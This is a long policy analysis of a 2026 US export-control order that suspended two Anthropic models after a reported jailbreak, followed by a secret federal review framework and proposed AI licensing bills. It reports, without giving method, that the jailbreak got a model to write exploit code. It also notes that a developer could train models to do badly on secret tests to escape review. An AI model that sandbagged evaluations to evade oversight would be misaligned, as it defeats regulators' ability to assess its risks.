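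Accounts often describe the 90 minutes as the deadline for obeying the letter. One example is Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over government records. The more detailed Axios account places the 90 minutes hours earlier, when officials had only made a request by phone.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the order, an is-informed letter that required Anthropic to get an individual license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. BIS normally uses such letters to control sales to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related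 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic shut both models off for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose an Ohio company has connected Fable to its bug-tracking software, and one of its engineers is an Indian citizen. When she files a bug, the software may send Fable a request on her behalf, and Anthropic sees only the company's account. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to look for such automatic connections. Individual licenses wouldn't have helped much, because Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access.

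On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick announced on X that BIS had reassessed the "diversion risks" and withdrawn the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

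By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several commitments Anthropic made to the government: earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. BIS might have written such duties into an ordinary license as conditions. Instead, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitments in his June 26 letter without describing them, and the public learned the details from the company.

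### What the government was worried about

Officials gave several reasons for the letter, nearly all anonymously and after the event. The main one was the jailbreak. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the jailbreak gave access to something like a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to We Got This Covered, a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings and that export controls were "a last resort".

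A second complaint was about the company's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) also cites reports of concern about unauthorized Chinese access. An official told Caputo and Curi that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

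These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier would address the jailbreak but wouldn't patch government computers. If the aim was to give defenders a head start, Anthropic could do little except wait. Without a written statement of reasons, outsiders can't tell which problem officials thought they had solved by June 30.

Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also says it had explicit government approval to release Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection. That is a weaker claim, because an official who stays silent may not have examined the model.

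Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran its own tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government had overreacted.

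Anthropic's comparison shows that this jailbreak gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere, but not what a better one would have given them. Officials may have cared more about a better jailbreak because Fable runs on the same model as Mythos. Fox Business reported that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful version, which Anthropic denies. Amazon's report would probably settle that dispute, but neither Amazon nor the government has published it.

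Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is only the company's summary of the researchers' views, but if it's accurate about the old safeguards, Commerce shut down a model whose protections its own testers rated highly.

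### The suspicion of retaliation

In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was still fighting the designation in court when the June letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the action could look to Anthropic like part of a vindictive campaign. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that anyone connecting the letter with the earlier disputes was wrong, and that the administration valued the company's technology.

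There are reasons to doubt that the order was part of a plan to punish Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in the company and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, and during that time it asked OpenAI to delay a release. Officials responded to the charge of selective treatment by telling Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos.

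But resentment seems to have played some part. One official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance and now felt that the company had "screwed us". Another person familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously. A licensor can reasonably consider whether a company will fix problems promptly, since the company's conduct affects the risk. But it should record that assessment so that a reviewer can distinguish a careless developer from one that officials dislike.

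### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first is a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a license for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will get them. This ground fits a worldwide rule badly, because it's hard to see how it covers every civilian user in a country such as Canada.

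Suppose an accountant in Toronto types a question into Fable and gets an answer. Commerce could argue that the export is the answer, access to the model, or the model itself.

The answer might qualify in some cases, because export law covers "technology", meaning roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another controlled item. If Fable gave the accountant working instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, Rozenshtein thinks they could arguably count. A summary of a tax form would not count. This theory therefore covers a small share of answers, while Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than a category of dangerous output. To defend a complete ban this way, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question again depends on the disputed facts.

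Access is a harder case for the government. BIS had taken the view that using cloud software remotely, like renting chips, is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The accountant never sees Fable's weights, design or code. BIS also explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology isn't a "release" of it, as Harvard Law Review points out.

Commerce's best reply may be that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. A skilled engineer can work backward from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering. But making a useful copy takes a huge number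 of questions, so the risk of distillation justifies limiting suspicious heavy users much better than it justifies banning the accountant.

The government's actions also suggest doubts about its power to control access. The pending Remote Access Security Act would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power, and BIS's November rule on rented computing controls the chips rather than the rental.

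Deemed-export rules fit best when a foreign employee inside Anthropic handles the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But restricting these employees was also the part of the order most likely to backfire because, as Rozenshtein observed, it could have kept some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards away from the model. Lutnick's second letter exempted them two weeks later.

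Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might be able to rely on the exception for published software. That argument seems weak. Anthropic made Fable widely available to use, but nobody outside the company could download the model. The company would also have to argue that its users had received the model, after arguing on the previous point that they hadn't.

Commerce had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown notes that BIS keeps a holding category for items it hasn't yet classified and could have used it to publish technical limits for models of concern. Every developer would then have known what the limits were. This would have taken longer, but the government had known about the planned release for some time.

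Anthropic had no quick appeal. It could have applied for a license and appealed a denial, but the government can legally take up to 90 days to decide an application. The appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS, whose superior had signed the letter. Congress has also exempted export controls from ordinary court review, though courts can generally still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its legal powers. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, made such a claim and asked a federal court to strike down the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left little for the court to decide.

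### The executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger version on May 21 but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

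Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to these partners, though many summaries describe them simply as 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts, so a model could spend a month with the government and another month with selected companies before public release.

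Trump's order includes a clause stating that nothing in the section containing it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of that clause. That is a fair political criticism, but legally the clause only prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power. Commerce used the export-control statute instead, and another clause in the order preserves the powers agencies already have. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on the disclaimer.

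### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news," and OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step". Twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Nobody has reported a letter or a formal license requirement in this case.

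The White House finished the voluntary framework around the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. Caputo and Curi learned some of the contents from people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It initially left out open-weight models. During the government's 30 days with a model, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

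Employees also get only limited access during the review. Protect Democracy takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework covers a danger that a license for public release would not cover, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. That makes the tests more relevant, because later training can change a model's abilities and safeguards. But it also means officials may find a serious problem a few weeks before launch, when the company is least willing to change anything.

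### Is it licensing?

The case for calling this licensing is that officials set the standard a model must meet, help choose its first users, and influence when everyone else gets it. One person familiar with the June events told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." An administration official said in the same article that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

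The government answers that the framework is voluntary and that the order disclaims any license requirement. It presents the Anthropic letter as a response to one company's refusal to cooperate. But in July, Under Secretary Kessler undercut the claim that the framework is voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

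The Anthropic directive was a true license requirement for 18 days. A developer that skips the framework's review breaks no published rule, so the framework is not a license requirement. But BIS has shown that it can make a release illegal within hours, which gives a company planning a launch a strong reason to treat the review as compulsory. OpenAI's compliance two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown fits this explanation. The company might have agreed anyway, since it had shared models with government testers before, but Altman's reaction makes that less likely.

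In some ways the developer is worse off than an ordinary applicant for an export license. BIS must meet a legal deadline, give reasons for a denial, and allow an appeal. Nothing known about the framework gives a developer any of these protections. If officials keep asking for two more weeks, the developer has no decision to challenge.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that major developers might stay out because the scheme is voluntary, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. This concern and the charge of coercion could both be right, because without public rules officials can demand a lot from a company they distrust and very little from one they like.

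For this reason the Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's. It presents this as a hypothetical, with no evidence that it has happened. But as long as the list of trusted partners is secret, outsiders have no obvious way to find out if it does.

### Who tests the models

Kessler told Congress in July that assessing models is the job of CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI already had arrangements to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These arrangements cover most of the leading American developers.

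CAISI has much less authority than access. The June order lets the NSA decide which models count as covered, and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the review. NIST is only one of the bodies they consult. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That doesn't fit well with Kessler's suggestion that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation, unless he meant the NSA's.

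CAISI's resources are small too. In May the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted more funding for CAISI, put the center's operating budget at $15 million, while BIS spends about $122 million a year on enforcement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent by law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

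The agencies with more authority also have problems. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The NSA has far more technical expertise but works mostly in secret. The order provided no new money for testing, and the Congressional Research Service found that it left the roles and resources for designing the tests unclear. The reports about the framework don't give the number of reviewers.

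Outsiders know little about the criteria. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, and the only known decisions concern Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. In late June there were also reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent the White House a letter asking about this and urging it to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

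If there was such an order, it wasn't a complete ban. NIST has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and has written about its successor. Publishing the faults of Chinese models is useful, but it doesn't help anyone judge how the government treats American ones.

By late 2026 the center had changed its name to CAISSI and was writing about "super intelligence" instead of AI. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on its draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what people can do. The guide may become the nearest thing to a public testing standard, but it won't show where the NSA has set the threshold.

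### The five questions

The questions used for chips and blacklisted buyers give these answers for the two episodes:

| Question | June directive | Review framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary, after talks involving the White House and Treasury | The NSA's director on which models are covered; several officials on the review |
| What information do they use? | Amazon's report, reportedly checked by the NSA | Classified cyber tests and up to 30 days' access |
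| What does the government publish? | The withdrawal, but neither the original letter nor the list of exempt users | The order, but not the framework or the partners |
| How does the rule change? | By letter, with immediate effect | At the White House's discretion, possibly without public notice |
| What gets past it? | Similar abilities in other models | Open-weight releases and developers outside the process |

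The directive had fewer checks than a sensitive chip sale. BIS normally consults three other departments about a single shipment of advanced chips, but Kessler testified that the directive had no interagency review and needed none, because the departments that review license applications don't have to sign off on is-informed letters. One official's signature could therefore take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Transformer describes the real decision as a struggle for influence among Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important than the others.

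Companies also had access to the framework's design. Nvidia staff took part in White House meetings about it, and Jensen Huang, a supporter of open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework then exempted open models. There are respectable arguments for the exemption, and the timing doesn't show that Huang obtained it. But without the drafts or a list of participants, the public can't check whether the exemption resulted from those arguments or from the meeting.

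In August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days. None of the four agencies had produced a record by September 1, when the group asked a court to intervene. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

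It is sensible to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the review, and attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most. These reasons don't extend to the framework's procedures. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the procedures appear to be unclassified, but a White House official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

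The companies in the meetings can plan their launches around the rules, an advantage their smaller competitors lack. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework's text published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

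The government's freedom to change the rule helped Anthropic get its models back in 18 days, when BIS was taking an average of 62 days to process ordinary license applications. A formal process might have avoided the shutdown, but it might also have taken much longer to end one. However, Lutnick can reimpose a control as easily as he can lift it with a post on X.

According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so Lutnick's letter mainly extended the block to people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable. The letter also didn't restrict other models. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, came from a Chinese developer that neither the letter nor the voluntary framework could bind.

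## Proposals to license frontier training, release and weights access

Congress has never passed a law requiring a license for an AI model, so in June 2026 Commerce had to rely on an export statute. Researchers and senators have been proposing a purpose-built law since 2023. In the early proposals, officials would have had to approve each powerful model or its developer. Most of the 2026 bills are weaker and rely on outside audits or a power to stop a release that looks dangerous.

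### From a licensing agency to outside audits

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023), written by a group that included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that a government that waits for harm may act too late, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training and are hard to contain once people are using the model or its weights have spread. The paper proposed safety standards and a duty to register and report. Its strongest option for enforcement was licensing, under which a developer would need permission to deploy a frontier model and possibly to train one. It gave 10^26 operations of training computation as an example of a trigger.

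That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for an independent licensing body. Licensing would cover "sophisticated" general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, who would have to test models before deployment and report incidents. A licensing trigger defined by example becomes outdated, since any serious developer in 2026 can match GPT-4.

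In December 2024, five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a more detailed bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. A new office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed models trained with more than 10^26 operations before deployment. The bill required the office to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

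Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would prohibit developers from deploying a model unless they join an Energy Department testing program and hand over what the department requests, which can include code, training data and weights. It doesn't require any particular test result, so a developer that cooperated could deploy a model that did badly on every test. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licenses.

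In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. They took it from a seven-week-old, 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The bill would license auditors instead of models. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to their unredacted records, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

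Two more proposals followed in September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

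| Proposal | What it would control | Trigger | Who decides | Test | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Development of advanced or high-risk models | No number; GPT-4 as an example | Independent body | The developer's safety programs | Enforcement and lawsuits, no amounts |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Any release outside the developer's custody | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Cooperation with testing, no pass mark | At least $1 million a day |
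| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Auditors need licenses; models need none | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for richer firms | Commerce Department | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, 2026 | Government may block a release | The most advanced capabilities | Still under discussion | Whether the model is unsafe | Unknown |
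| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Development and public deployment | Advanced AI, with some abilities banned outright | New AI department | Rules the department would write | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for firms |

None of the 2025 and 2026 proposals looks close to passing. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote in September, but House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that haven't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and members are already preparing for AI legislation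 (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*), but Trump could still veto it.

### How the bills compare with the record

Both current bills with a computation threshold set it at 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that. A developer could also stay under the threshold on purpose by trimming a planned run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations by 5%, and the model would lose almost no ability. Nvidia, by contrast, gave up most of the H100's processing power to make the H20 legal in China. The FRONTIER Act does, however, count later substantial modifications toward the total, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run in two.

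Neither bill makes it easy to lower the computation threshold. The Energy Department could propose a new definition under the Risk Evaluation Act, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds by rule, and the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. Officials could therefore raise the thresholds when companies find the rules too broad, but would need Congress to act when developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

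The financial tests in the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) have another gap. The bill requires annual audits only for "large" developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would escape the audit. The bill counts AI spending however a company accounts for it, so the drafters did think about avoidance. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap.

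The FRONTIER Act guards against private interference much better than the letter Anthropic received. An emergency order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and then go to court. Congress receives every order. The act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though a secretary might still use export controls by citing another ground, such as diversion.

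These safeguards apply when the secretary acts, but several of the worst allegations about chips concern failures to act. Lutnick and Kessler reportedly held up Trump-approved restrictions on suspected diverters. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent danger has 72 hours to tell the secretary, but the summary mentions no deadline for the secretary to respond. The secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the auditors, whereas Romney's bill called for a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Similarly, under the reported Senate draft, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but nobody seems to have a way to challenge a release that officials wrongly allowed.

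Auditors also need oversight. A Supermicro manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to inspect a buyer, and under the FRONTIER Act developers would choose and presumably pay the firms that assess them. The bill provides for an annual GAO report on whether these firms are independent, but having officials assign the auditors would probably do more to keep them independent.

The Risk Evaluation Act covers fewer stages of a model's development and use. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, supports the bill but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill is slightly stronger than that suggests, because anyone who starts a covered training run counts as a developer and must hand over materials on request. The Energy Department could therefore ask early if it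 knew about the run, but companies have no duty to announce one. The bill also covers foreign developers who release models for use in the United States, although the $1 million daily penalty would be difficult to collect from a company in China.

A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has revenue above $5 billion over three years, or an average of at least $4.6 million a day. A single fine of $1 million a day would take about 22% of the smallest such developer's revenue, but less than half a percent from a company with $100 billion in annual revenue. The larger company might pay the fine for a few weeks to beat a rival to market. Defying an emergency order would be much harder to treat as a cost of business, because the fine rises to $10 million a day and willful violations are crimes.

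Sanders and Casar's bill has the opposite problem. It would ban models with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or help design weapons. Models already on sale can do some of these things to a degree, so officials would have to decide how much is too much. Since those decisions could shut down a company, companies and politicians would press the officials hard.

### One set of weights, three licenses

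Suppose an American developer has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Five foreign partners, including a Japanese telecom company and a cloud provider in the Gulf, ask for copies of the weights so they can search their own code for flaws. Some of them can't legally send that code to an American server. The request is reasonable, but anyone who stole a copy could use it for hacking, and nobody could disable it.

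A training license would come too early to resolve the case, because the developer applying for it would have only a plan for a general-purpose model and no foreign partners. If the plan was for 6 × 10^25 operations, a licensing threshold of 10^26 would not have covered it. With a lower threshold, officials could have required tests during training and strong protection for the weights. Those conditions would help prevent theft from the developer and might reveal the hacking ability early, but they would not address a partner's security unless the license also restricted transfers.

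A release license gives officials a finished model to test. They might find the hacking ability and approve a public version with classifiers that block dangerous requests. That approval shouldn't extend to the weights, because a partner who received them could remove the safeguards. A law that covers only public release wouldn't apply to that transfer. The Risk Evaluation Act would, because it counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, but the developer could still send the weights once it had cooperated with the testing program.

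Requiring a license to transfer model weights targets the actual danger. Officials would know which partners would receive the weights and could inspect their sites. They could also ask whether each partner needed a copy or could manage with network access. But the license couldn't undo a leak by a partner's employee.

Reviewing the applications one at a time would also hide much of the risk. If each partner independently has a 3% chance a year of losing its copy, the chance that a given partner does so within three years is 1 − 0.97^3, or about 9%. The chance that at least one of five partners does so is 1 − 0.97^15, or about 37%. Five reviewers could each find 9% acceptable and together approve a 37% risk that none of them would have accepted. H200 licenses raise a milder version of this problem, for which BIS has a volume cap. The equivalent for weights would be a limit on the number of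 outside copies of a model, which officials would have to set before the first application.

Officials would probably do best to refuse most of the copies, offer supervised access instead, and perhaps allow one copy at a site they had inspected. The Gulf provider's application might be the difficult one. If its chairman had business ties to the president's family, as G42's reportedly does, a reviewer who wanted to refuse the application would need protection that none of these bills clearly provides.

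The FRONTIER Act would leave control of the transfer largely to the developer's own safety plan and auditor. The secretary could step in only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. By the time a leak made the danger imminent, the copies would already be abroad and an order to the developer couldn't retrieve them.

### Would licensing protect the big companies?

A license imposes fixed costs, which large companies can spread over more revenue. Suppose compliance costs $10 million per model. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier, so compliance would add 7%. If the trigger fell to 10^25 operations, the smallest covered run would cost about $14 million and compliance would add 71%. A lower trigger would therefore catch more of the dangerous models but also protect incumbents more. An approval process that takes months would also hurt startups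 more, because a startup may have only one product.

Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter post critical of both licensing and the June order, quotes David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The post suggests that the shutdown might help Anthropic by setting a precedent for the licensing system it supposedly wants. Days earlier, Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A company's support for a rule that benefits it is weak evidence of its motives, because it may also sincerely believe in the rule.

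The evidence suggests that AI companies' influence on policy leads mostly to weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. The interviews show how experts think this influence works but don't measure how much of it there is. Control over information is directly relevant to licensing because an applicant usually knows far more about its model than the official does.

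Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has made a similar complaint, saying that technology executives write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them. If he is right, a licensing law might protect incumbents while being too weak to stop them, because companies that write the conditions can choose ones they already meet. A high licensing threshold and waivers for small developers would reduce the harm to competition, but they wouldn't stop a large developer from lobbying over its own application, as Nvidia did over its chips.

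### Can officials judge a model in advance?

Anderljung and colleagues wanted early oversight because dangerous abilities are hard to predict, but that unpredictability also makes a training license hard to administer. Such a license makes more sense as permission to proceed in stages. The developer could train up to an agreed point, test, and continue if the results were acceptable. The developer would have to be willing to stop after a bad result, which is hard with thousands of chips sitting idle.

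Tests of finished models are better but will still produce many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. If 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, it will flag about 12 models, ten of them safe. A licensor who refused every flagged model would block about five safe models for each dangerous one. The sensible response to a flag is a second, more demanding test, which takes time and skilled staff.

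R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, objects to the whole approach. After the Anthropic order, it argued that export controls work only where officials can inspect physical goods, which they can't do with a cloud model. This is a strong argument against licensing users by nationality, since anyone can hide their location and an American can forward the model's answers to foreigners. It is much weaker against a training license, because training a frontier model takes a large data center. Its strength against a license for weights falls in between, since officials can inspect an approved copy but can't rule out others.

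### Rivals who don't need a license

An American license doesn't stop a Chinese developer from training or publishing a similar model. If American companies are six months ahead and a review takes 90 days, the review uses up half the lead before customers see the new model. R Street also warns that foreign governments will build their own models if Washington can cut them off without explanation. Some may download Chinese ones. For ordinary models, these drawbacks are large and the security benefit is close to zero.

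For a model with a new dangerous ability, the same six-month gap is a reason to require a license. Software companies get six months to find and fix flaws before attackers elsewhere have comparable tools. A developer denied a license to export the weights can still use the model, so it loses some sales but little research time. The benefit of licensing shrinks as the gap narrows.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants strong regulation in democracies, combined with chip controls and better security to hold China back, according to Newsweek. His position is consistent, but it makes the case for regulation depend on controls that have leaked badly. Sanders and Casar would require the government to seek international agreements. MIRI regards such agreements as the most likely solution, though members would need a way to check that others were complying.

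### Are weights speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a license to post encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government loosened the rules before those judges reached a decision. A developer that wanted to publish model weights could argue that it was also sharing research results.

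The comparison between model weights and source code is imperfect. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, so weights are closer to a finished machine. Researchers do study weights to understand models, though, and publishing them lets other people check the developer's claims. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way.

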